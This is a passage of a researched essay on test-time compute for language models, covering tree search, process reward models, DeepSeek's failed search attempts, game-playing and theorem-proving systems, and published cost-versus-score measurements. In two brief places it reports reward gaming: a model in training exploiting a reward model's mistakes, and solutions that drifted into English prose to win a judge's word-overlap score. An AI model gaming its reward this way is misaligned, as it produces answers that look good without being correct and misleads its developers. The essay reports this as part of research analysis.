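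According to The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms*, the whole search cost about $40 and took 160 minutes. The best rule, in its economical setting, matched the accuracy of a 64-answer vote with about 70% fewer tokens. The rule tracks how the model's confidence changes over several rounds, starts new attempts when confidence stalls, and drops an attempt only if it keeps disagreeing with the majority. It also worked on a different model and on science questions. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) extends the method to individual users, who may prioritize accuracy, waiting time or cost.

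In that comparison, AutoTTS reached the ceiling sooner but didn't raise it. The researchers tested it mostly on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the rules can't yet handle tree search. A better model can raise the limit on voting because its most common answer is right more often.

### Finished games and finished answers

A Go program can score every finished game exactly, whereas a language model usually has no exact way to check its answer to a new question. Exact scores also help a Go program judge unfinished positions. AlphaGo Zero's value function made mistakes, but it learned from the exact results of practice games, and when a search reached the end of a game, the program used the true result instead of the estimate.

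Cobbe's verifier also learned from exact labels, since the training problems had known answers, but it had nothing to correct it on a new problem. Searching more in Go also means checking more, because the program plays on and evaluates the positions that follow, while sampling a hundred more answers to a word problem adds candidates without improving the check. Jones's toy model leaves out the difficulty of checking, so it describes coverage better than it describes the accuracy of a program that has to choose one answer. Mathematics in a formal language is much closer to Go, because a proof checker determines whether a proof is correct.

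### What sampling reveals about trained reasoning

Researchers also use coverage to study what reinforcement learning adds to a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training, allowing each many attempts per question. It found that the original model already had all the trained model's ways of reasoning, and could solve some problems that the trained model no longer could. On this view, the training makes good answers more frequent without adding new ones.

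That would still be a large gain in practice. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts needs a nearly perfect verifier to be useful, while one that is right 60 times in a hundred needs only a vote among a few samples. In effect, training has taught the model to do the selection itself. "Already present" is also a weak claim, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so its coverage approaches 100% with enough samples. The number of samples needed is what matters, and an experiment with a few hundred attempts can't distinguish a solution with a probability of one in a billion from one that the model can't produce. On tests that check only the final answer, lucky guesses also raise the original model's coverage.

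*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that training can raise the limit on what a model solves in many attempts. Its method finds problems at the edge of that limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved in 256 attempts both rose, for models from three families. Since the teacher supplied the new patterns, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found them alone.

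Repeated sampling can therefore estimate how much a model would gain from better selection among answers it already gives, but it can't stand in for a longer chain of thought. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared the two methods on 500 MATH questions with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Letting the model think longer, up to 8,192 tokens, used tokens more efficiently than voting over shorter answers, though voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the answers ran in parallel. This agrees with Noam Brown's remark that parallel methods trade efficiency for speed. The experiment doesn't show whether the longer chains did better because they considered more alternatives or because they had room for more steps of calculation.

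## Experiments with tree search on language models

Voting and re-ranking use only finished answers. In re-ranking, a judge scores several answers and the program returns the best. With either method, a model that goes wrong in its first line still spends tokens on the rest. On the methodological reading of Brown's argument, language models should be able to avoid this waste by searching over half-written answers, as AlphaGo searched over positions. Since 2023 researchers have tried this on ordinary text, with mixed results. They have also tried it on board games and formal proofs, which have features useful for search that ordinary text lacks.

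### A puzzle that suits tree search

In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), the best-known attempt, Yao, Yu and colleagues use short pieces of text called thoughts as the moves. They argue that a thought should be small enough for the model to propose several different ones, and big enough for it to judge whether each one helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to write coherently. A person has to choose the size for each task, whereas the rules of Go define what a move is.

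The main test in "Tree of Thoughts" was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the player can calculate 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6, then multiply the results. Each thought is one equation, so a solution takes three thoughts. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposes equations and works out which numbers are left. It then rates its chances of reaching 24 from those numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and does this three times to reduce noise. The program continues from the five best options. GPT-4 acts as policy, simulator and value function without special training for these roles.

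| Method | Success on 100 fairly hard puzzles |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one option per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five options per step | 74% |

The search solved more puzzles than 100 separate chains did between them, and it generated fewer tokens, about 5,500 per puzzle against 6,700. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation, so the rest of their tokens were wasted. Yao and colleagues list a higher price for the search, $0.74 against $0.47, but their other figures imply token prices that would put it at about $0.37. Either the price or the token count is probably wrong.

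The puzzle is also small. There are six ways to pick two of the four numbers, and each pair gives at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). The first move has up to 36 options, the second 18 and the third 6, so there are at most 3,888 lines of play. An ordinary program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can guide a search, but on a problem where positions are fairly easy to judge because they contain only two or three small numbers.

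When GPT-3.5, a weaker model, both proposed and judged the equations, success fell to 19%. It was 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 judging, and 31% with the roles swapped, so good proposals mattered more than good judgment. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) similarly reports that larger models excel at generating steps but not at judging them. These results complicate the comparison with AlphaGo, whose search depended on a value function that improved along with its policy.

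In a harder test on 20 crosswords of five by five letters, tree search got 60% of the words right and completed four puzzles, while a chain of thought got 16% of the words right. The program abandons a branch when GPT-4 decides that some remaining clue has no possible answer. But GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", and errors like this made the search discard correct grids. Without this pruning, the program came across the correct solution to four puzzles, including three it could not solve with pruning, but its overall accuracy fell because it used so many of its 100 steps on hopeless branches.

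Gains were small on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. On 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the score rose from 86 to 90, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a writing task, GPT-4 drafted five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. The resulting passages averaged 7.56 out of 10, but passages made by revising a first draft up to five times averaged 7.67. According to Yao and colleagues, tree search can use 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought.

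### Scoring each step

GPT-4 produced its ratings from a prompt. Researchers can instead train a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, but training it requires a label for every step. People can mark the steps by hand, which is slow and expensive. A program can also cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and use the share of completions that reach the known answer as the label.

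The automatic labels are noisy. If a step's true success rate is 30%, an estimate from eight completions will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and even at eight completions per step, a 20-step solution needs 160. The label also depends on the model that finishes the solution, so a good step that the model can't follow up will get a low score. AlphaGo Zero could generate as many labelled games as it needed, but for text someone has to supply questions with known answers.

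A step can also be correct without being useful. In a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the sentence "2 is an even number" is true but does not advance the proof. A search guided by correctness will rank it above a bold step that might be wrong. If the program multiplies the scores of the steps, it will also favor short solutions, since ten steps with a score of 0.95 each give 0.60 and two such steps give 0.90. This may be related to Snell and colleagues' finding that their beam search returned solutions only one or two steps long.

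Some systems have nevertheless made step scores work in mathematics. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) guided a tree search with a process reward model and used the search for self-training, in which a language model learns from solutions it produced itself. In rStar-Math, introduced by Guan and colleagues in 2025, each move is a step containing an explanation and a piece of Python code, which the program runs as a check, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Starting from 747,000 problems, the developers used Monte Carlo tree search to write solutions, trained both the policy and the step scorer on them, and repeated this for four rounds. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scorer judged steps by preference, which avoids having to give each one an exact grade.

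rStar-Math applied AlphaZero's training loop to written mathematics. With only seven billion parameters, it scored 90.0% on MATH, ahead of o1-preview, the early public version of o1, and solved 53.3% of the problems on AIME, a demanding American competition for school students.

A model of the same size also reached that level without tree search. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it to imitate the long chains of thought of its much larger reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the small model, giving one answer per question, scored 92.8% on 500 MATH questions and 55.5% on the 2024 AIME. It had learned from a far stronger model, so the comparison does not show that rStar-Math's search was useless.

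### How accurate the judge has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a judge must be before tree search beats re-ranking. A model with 13 billion parameters wrote database queries, as well as Python programs to solve word problems, and each move in the search was a clause of a query or a line of code. They built an artificial judge that had the right answers but reversed its verdict at random a fixed share of the time.

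Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge's accuracy was 80% or less, and overtook it at about 90%. Tree search may be more sensitive to accuracy because it relies on the judge at every step. Suppose a solution has five steps, and at each step the judge must choose between one right and one wrong continuation. If the search never backtracks, a judge with 80% accuracy makes all five choices correctly 33% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy does so 59% of the time. Re-ranking needs the judge to be right only once, if a correct answer is among the candidates.

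Chen and colleagues did let their search go back, but its scoring of half-written programs had another weakness. The model finished each half-written program several times, and the search gave it the highest score among the finished versions. If a wrong program has a 10% chance of an undeserved high score, at least one of five wrong programs gets one 41% of the time. AlphaZero averages its estimates, which lets some errors cancel. The 90% threshold may therefore be partly a result of this scoring method.

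Real judges mostly fell short of that level. Chen and colleagues gave each judge pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, and counted how often it scored the right one higher. Guessing would give 50%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored between 49% and 62% on the three data sets, and GPT-4 Turbo between 76% and 94%. Seeing whether a query ran and what it returned raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49% to 80% on the hardest set. On word problems, running the programs raised it only from 62% to 71%, probably because a program with faulty reasoning usually runs without an error. The code checks in rStar-Math may well miss the same kind of mistake.

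With these judges, tree search never did significantly better than re-ranking. On the easier set of queries, re-ranking with the best judge got 70.3% correct and tree search got 67.5%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. With one judge, it took 296 seconds per query on the harder set, compared with 17 for re-ranking.

Optimising against a poor judge could also make answers much less accurate. In one test, the model revised its solutions to word problems over several rounds and began to write explanations in English instead of Python. The judge scored these highly because they shared words with the question, even though they could not run as code. Accuracy fell to 10%, compared with 39% for a single answer.

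Even with a perfect judge, the gains were only moderate, with tree search getting 76.2% of the easier queries right and re-ranking 71.0%. The gap on word problems was larger, 73% to 64%, but tree search ran on only 100 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. A perfect judge of finished programs can still fail as a value function for half-written ones. If none of the finished versions is correct, every half-written program scores zero, and the search has no basis for choosing between them. On the harder queries, Chen and colleagues examined 25 cases where tree search failed but repeated correction succeeded. In 12 of them, the search had picked the wrong option among equally scored ones.

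### DeepSeek's failed attempt

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search and process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, then trained the model by reinforcement learning without them. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and people can't label enough of them. A model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but did not help enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

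For the tree search, the researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the program could treat each one as a move. A pre-trained value model guided the search. Its answers then became training data for both the policy and the value model. This is again AlphaZero's loop, but DeepSeek could not get the loop to improve the model reliably as it scaled up training.

DeepSeek's first explanation is the number of possible moves. A language model typically chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and the mathematical examples used to train R1 average about 6,000 tokens. That allows around 10^30,000 texts, compared with about 10^767 lines of play in Jang's naive tree for Go. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that the policy would never write, but the number of sensible ones is still enormous. Treating whole steps rather than tokens as moves makes the tree shallower, but the number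 of possible sentences is unlimited.

DeepSeek therefore capped the number of continuations of each step, and the search could then get stuck among poor solutions. If one in 20 of the model's proposals contains the idea a problem requires and the program allows five continuations, all five will lack the idea 77% of the time, and running more simulations on them will not find it. In Go, by contrast, the program can list every legal move, so a strong move is always available to the search even if the policy gives it a low probability.

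The other explanation is that the value model, which guides every step of the search, is hard to train for such fine-grained judgments. DeepSeek reports that tree search with a value model trained in advance can improve answers at test time. The attempt to improve the model repeatedly through its own search failed. The appendix gives no figures for either method, so one can't tell how close the attempt came to succeeding.

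### Jang's explanation

Eric Jang offered a related explanation in a May 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*). He said that the PUCT rule relies on visit counts, but a language model will almost never produce the same sentence twice. Repeat visits to a move in Go let the search find the opponent's best reply, whereas each new sentence in text is a new move with no history, so its value rests on a single estimate that nothing prompts the search to revisit.

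PUCT also uses the policy's probability for each move. If a model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of one half, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in a million. With a constant of 1, the rule's bonus for a neglected move would be less than 0.00003 after 800 simulations. That would be too small to affect the choice, so the program would extend whichever step has the highest value estimate. This fits Jang's worry that the rule might be too greedy and find obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

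A program can avoid this by sampling a few continuations, treating them as the complete list of moves and giving them equal probabilities. PUCT then behaves as it does in Go. But this again limits the number of continuations the search can consider at each step, which DeepSeek blamed for searches getting stuck.

Jang's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, stressed the value of improving one move at a time. In Go, a search can find a better next move without playing the game to the end, and the network can learn from that move directly. When a reasoning model gets a question right, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the whole chain of thought, whether or not each part helped. Patel suggested there is no way to improve a single step of reasoning without solving the whole problem. Jang thought this claim was too strong. He expects some form of forward search to return, and thinks mathematics would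 suit it better than, say, a business negotiation, because mathematics has a more rigid logical structure.

Researchers are still looking for a form of tree search that suits language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) combines tree search with reinforcement learning. Its program chooses the next step to extend from all the open branches of the tree instead of starting each simulation at the root, so repeated visits to the same early step matter less. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites applications from hardware design to machine translation.

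### Language models that play board games

If tree search struggles with language models because they lack a simulator, a reliable value function and a limited list of moves, it should work again for a language model that has all three. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, came close to testing this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. It uses the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but it was trained only on game data and can't hold a conversation.

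The model reads a position as text and writes out possible moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from game engines, such as Stockfish for chess. It can also write the position that follows a move, so it can serve as its own simulator. The positions it wrote were right almost every time on chess puzzles, and 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play. At 99.6% per move, if mistakes are independent, it would get every position in a ten-move line right about 96% of the time.

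The researchers then added a Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero. In chess, the program used the model instead of a game engine to list the legal moves, update the board and recognise the end of a game. If the model produced text in the wrong format, the program stopped exploring that branch.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
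| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The gain of 286 points means that the searching version should score about 84% against the version without search. The absolute ratings are rough because the researchers tied them to the ratings of chess engines in fast games, which the searching model would be too slow to play. From 100 to 2,000 simulations, the rating rose by about 170 points for each tenfold increase in search, compared with about 425 points implied by Jones's results in Hex. Limited room for improvement in chess and its frequent draws could explain some of the difference, so the slower rise doesn't by itself show that the language model searches badly.

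In Connect Four, 1,000 simulations added about 400 points, and in Hex, 500 simulations added about 335. These figures slightly overstate the gain from search, because the versions without it used a cruder method to turn the model's output into a move. In chess, that method lowered the rating by about 50 points. In Hex, the program used an exact game engine because the model had not learned to track the board well enough. Schultz and colleagues describe the gains from search in Hex as similar to those in chess, so a learned simulator seems good enough if it is nearly always right.

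They also trained a version of the model to write the search out as text. Its training examples were search trees up to three moves deep, written in the order a program would search them, with positions that Stockfish had evaluated. In one example, the model first rates one chess move highest, then writes out the replies to its top three choices and switches to the only move that wins. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and the model played better as its trees got larger. The model writes the whole search as a chain of thought in a single pass, without a separate program to manage the tree.

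These experiments show that a transformer that reads and writes text can support an AlphaZero-style search, so the obstacle to doing the same with ordinary text must lie in the tasks and the available training signals. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on large amounts of game data and reliable engines to label it, and that how to design good value functions for general conversation is still an open question.

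### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics covers far more varied problems than a board game, but it still has an exact simulator and verifier. In the Lean language, a proof state lists what remains to be proved, and a tactic is a command that changes this state, for example by simplifying an equation. Lean applies the tactic and returns the new state, or rejects it with an error. When nothing remains to be proved, Lean has checked the whole proof.

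Google DeepMind's AlphaProof runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search to handle tactics that split a proof into several goals. A Go player needs only one good move in a position, but a prover has to prove every goal, so the search treats the split as an "AND node". If three independent goals each have an 80% chance of success, the chance of proving all three is 51%. The search should therefore spend most of its effort on the goal most likely to fail.

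*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the training reward as normally binary, with a completed proof counted as a success and anything else as a failure. An earlier system, Hypertree Proof Search, adapted Monte Carlo tree search to proofs, and AlphaProof added a value network in the style of AlphaZero. AlphaProof's developers got most of their training problems by automatically translating ordinary mathematics into Lean. A mistranslated theorem does less harm than a wrong answer in a set of word problems, because the theorem is still an exercise and Lean still judges any proof of it correctly.

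AlphaProof can also use test-time compute for reinforcement learning. It continues to train on the problem it is trying to solve, which improves its policy, whereas AlphaGo's network stayed fixed during a match. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a later system that writes lemmas (intermediate results) informally, translates them into Lean and searches for formal proofs. That system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

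Neither medal shows how much search contributed, because the trained network, the supply of problems and learning at test time all helped. Only a comparison of the same network with and without search would separate their effects. But the results show that search can work without a short list of legal moves, since tactics can contain arbitrary expressions and their number is therefore unlimited. Tactics are often short, and a model may propose the same one repeatedly, which makes visit counts more useful than they are for sentences. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers commonly treat each tactic as a discrete action.

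DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search on both kinds of problem. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) combined it with feedback from a proof assistant. Five months later, the company reported that it had failed to make the method work for general reasoning. The contrast suggests that the proof assistant may have helped, but the two projects also differed in other ways.

Even with an exact checker, a prover can explore without an explicit tree. Kimina-Prover (2025) mixes ordinary reasoning with pieces of Lean code in its chain of thought, and its training includes feedback from Lean, so much of the exploration can happen inside the text. Work on explicit search has also continued. In 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* applied it to formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, and *NanoProof* introduced an open Lean prover intended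 to be efficient.

### Whether the missing parts explain the gap

The successful and unsuccessful attempts differ broadly as the explanations of DeepSeek and Jang would predict.

| Task | Result of a move | Source of value estimates | Effect of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Simple arithmetic | GPT-4's ratings of a few numbers | 74%, against 49% coverage for 100 chains |
| Database queries | More text | Language model that can run the query | No significant gain over re-ranking |
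| General reasoning at DeepSeek | More text | Trained value model | Training did not improve reliably |
| Chess | Nearly exact, from the model | Training on Stockfish's evaluations | Up to 286 Elo |
| Proofs in Lean | Exact | Training on proofs that Lean has checked | Medal-level systems; search's share unknown |

An exact simulator matters less than the table might suggest, because adding a sentence to a text is trivial. But nobody can reliably judge whether the new text is good. Lean solves this problem by rejecting invalid steps immediately, and the chess model solves it by learning from an engine that evaluates every position. The successful cases all have a reliable source of information about unfinished work.

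rStar-Math is a partial exception. It had neither Lean nor an engine, yet its search improved its own policy over four rounds. Known answers and executable code apparently gave it good enough labels in mathematics. DeepSeek also had known answers for many of its training questions, so labels can't be the whole explanation for its failure. Its model also had to deal with a wider range of tasks, and code can't check most of their steps.

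These results support the methodological reading by showing that AlphaGo-style search can work for a language model if something reliable scores the intermediate steps. They support the quantitative reading much less. The gains in chess were modest next to AlphaGo Zero's gain of 2,130 points, and none of the experiments measured how much extra training would have matched the gain from search in ordinary reasoning.

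A cleaner test would give one model the same theorems in prose and in Lean, with equal computation for tree search, sampling and long chains of thought. Researchers could also weaken the checker gradually, as Chen and colleagues did with their artificial judge, to see at what point the gain from search disappears.

### What a failed attempt can show

DeepSeek's researchers warn that their failures don't mean the methods can't produce good reasoning models. A training loop can fail because its first value model is too weak to start improving, because the cap on continuations is too low, or because of an ordinary bug. When Jang rebuilt AlphaGo, bugs in how his program used tree search to label moves spoiled his early data. He warned that one can draw convincing scaling curves from bad data without learning anything about the method.

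Jang recalled that computer scientists had long regarded Go as intractable, until learned networks guided the search. A language model could similarly become good enough at judging its own partial work to make tree search worthwhile, although *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* suggests that this ability improves less with model size than the ability to propose steps does.

The 90% threshold is also based on one small model, a few tasks and one search design in early 2024. GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge in that study clearly above the threshold, scoring 94% on word problems. Chen and colleagues never used it to guide a search, because it was too expensive.

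## Measurements of reasoning models that think longer

After its attempt at tree search failed, DeepSeek trained R1 without any search program. The developers gave the model questions with known answers, let it write text of any length before answering, and rewarded correct answers. OpenAI has kept the details of o1 secret, so R1 is the best-documented case of a model learning to use more test-time compute.

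### How training lengthens the chain of thought

The simplest example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained on the way to R1. DeepSeek started from a language model fresh from pre-training and showed it no worked examples written by people. During training the model wrote 16 answers to each question, as Brown notes in his Stanford slides. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code the model had written, and rewarded the correct ones. The training algorithm, GRPO, then turned each answer's reward r into a score

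(r − m) / s

where m is the average reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Training makes text like that of the positive-scoring answers more likely and text like that of the negative-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, each of those scores +1.73 and each wrong answer scores −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets at least one of 16 answers right only 15% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% chance does so less than 2% of the time. These low odds give a concrete reason for Brown's belief that reasoning methods would have done almost nothing for GPT-2.

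The reward did not depend on length, but accuracy and length both rose during training. DeepSeek's report on R1 puts R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME at about 16% before this training and above 70% after it, while its answers grew to thousands of tokens. Presumably the longer answers in each group of 16 were right more often, so training favoured habits that lengthen an answer, such as checking a result or trying another method. This doesn't prove that length caused the accuracy, because a model that reasons better might also write more. Testing that requires varying the length while keeping the model fixed.

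AlphaZero's programmers gave it a fixed search rule, PUCT, which determines which move to examine next however good or bad the network is. R1-Zero had no such rule and learned for itself when to go back and how many alternatives to try. Brown told Latent Space that developers had built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning, and that a reasoning model given the plain question made them unnecessary and often did better. He helped build those models, so he is not a neutral judge, but DeepSeek's experience agrees with his.

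### What o1's charts measured

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME. Accuracy rises with training compute in the first chart and with test-time compute, the compute the model uses to answer, in the second. Both charts measure accuracy with one answer per question, without voting. *Scaling inference* describes the second chart as accuracy rising at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. For example, if ten times as much compute adds 15 points, a hundred times as much adds 30.

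The second chart supports the weak reading of Brown's argument, because the gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Together, the two charts are almost enough to work out an exchange rate between training and thinking, by comparing how much extra of each adds ten points. But OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, so nobody outside the company can do this.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the future of AI, thought many people had misread the charts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025), he argued that a logarithmic horizontal axis makes a disappointing result look like steady progress. A straight line on the o1 chart means that steady gains in performance require exponentially more compute, whereas on charts of computer chips, which put the logarithm on the vertical axis, it means that performance itself grows exponentially.

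Ord described exponentially rising cost as characteristic of brute force, which repeats the same basic approach. He compared o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Bradley Brown's team simply drew thousands of samples and got curves that also look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it, but he found little evidence for this in the published data.

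The shape of the curve is a weak basis for either conclusion. Jones's Hex programs needed ten times the training compute for every further 500 Elo, which is also a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If logarithmic returns made o1 a brute-force method, they would make the game programs one too. A good method differs from a poor one in the slope of the line and the height at which it levels off. Ord illustrates this with alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines a sensible opponent would never allow. Pruning halves the exponent in the computation needed to look ahead, so a program can look about twice as far with the same computation. The computation still grows exponentially with depth, but the slope of the line doubles.

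His complaint about o3 was more specific. OpenAI had reported that o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, while o1 reached about 32%. The cheaper version of o3 used more than 10 times as much compute as the cheapest o1. The expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also trained o3 further for this benchmark. Since the company never ran the two models at equal cost, it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better model.

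Ord also estimated that the cost of the expensive result would fall a thousandfold in five years if the cost of a given performance fell about fourfold a year. The drop came much sooner. Less than two years after the o3 result, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. Some of that improvement may come from training aimed at such puzzles. Ord's objection to comparing models at unequal cost still holds, but the drop shows how risky it is to assume that letting a model think longer will always cost what it does today.

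### When more thinking stops helping, or hurts

For a while, extra compute often didn't improve models' results. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, ran them as agents that used tools and worked through a task in many steps. According to AISI, many models used to level off quickly on cybersecurity tasks because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures.

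Gema and colleagues, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), built tasks on which reasoning models did worse the longer they reasoned. Some were trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Claude models were increasingly distracted by these details with longer reasoning, while OpenAI's models were less affected by them but were misled when a question resembled a famous problem. All the models struggled to stay focused on long deductive puzzles.

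The team looked for tasks where longer reasoning would fail, so these results are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. They do show that a model can't always ignore useless thinking. A Go program that searches a pointless line adds a poor branch to its tree and moves on, but a language model's pointless reasoning stays in the text and affects every later token. Nau found that longer search could also mislead game programs, though there the evaluation function caused the problem.

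### Plotting score against cost

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown, like Ord, proposed that researchers publish curves of performance against compute. He told The Transcript Desk that reporting a single number per benchmark has made little sense since a simple prompt for a chain of thought could raise the score.

In his Stanford slides he uses GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, as an example. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, so comparing their scores isolates the effect of using more compute on each answer. Cost also matters when comparing models from different companies. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about the same, 84.6%, at $13.62 per task.

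Brown also wants curves for safety reasons. His slides note that developers usually test, on a budget below $100, whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, but a determined state could easily spend $10 million. If the score is still rising at $100, the test misses what the model can do with a larger budget.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed several ways to summarise a rising curve in a July note. These can give different results. Many curves are log-linear, like o1's, where each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. Others follow a power law, where each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. If the score is a probability of success, neither pattern can continue past 100%, so METR suggests counting "nines" of reliability instead. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, as does going from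 99% to 99.9%, although the first gains nine percentage points and the second less than one. A curve that seems to flatten when plotted in percentages may be a straight line when plotted in nines.

METR also discusses the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an AI system does at least as well as a person given the same budget. Suppose a system scores 40 on some task for $1 and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget, while a person scores 0 for $1 and gains 20. The system is ahead until both reach 80 points at $10,000. If the person gained only 18 points per tenfold increase, the crossing point would be $100,000. A small error in either slope can therefore move the horizon a lot, and the same sensitivity made it difficult to convert AlphaGo Zero's Elo gain into training compute. METR draws the human curve as steeper because it thinks that, on most tasks today, people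 still gain more from extra time than AI agents do.

The best evidence on where the curves keep rising comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits, and had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers, with feedback after each on whether it was right in one version of the test and no feedback in the other.

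Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), though the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. In the version with feedback, the models were told whether their answers were right. This helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, so on these benchmarks the models were not good enough at judging their own answers. The version with feedback is generous, because most users don't have a perfect verifier, and it measures something close to coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

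AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. Task length therefore grew sevenfold with 20 times the compute, or about 1.6 times with each doubling.

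In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. METR notes that OpenAI published a curve of the model's probability of solving this problem at different levels of test-time compute. But researchers draw such a curve only after they know that the model can solve the problem, so it leaves out problems the model would never solve. A set of unsolved problems chosen in advance would give a less optimistic picture because it could include those failures.

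### Beyond the compute used in training

A model trained on chains of at most 100,000 tokens might gain nothing from a chain of a million. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for performance that keeps rising beyond the compute per task used in training. To prevent one unusually long training task from distorting the comparison, Tillman sets the reference point N so that tasks using more than N account for only 1% of all training compute.

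He describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain past N divided by the gain predicted by extending the curve from below N. Suppose a model's score rises 10 points per tenfold increase and reaches 60% at N. Extending the line predicts 80% at 100 times N. If the model actually scores 70%, it has made half the predicted gain, so its slope there is 0.5.

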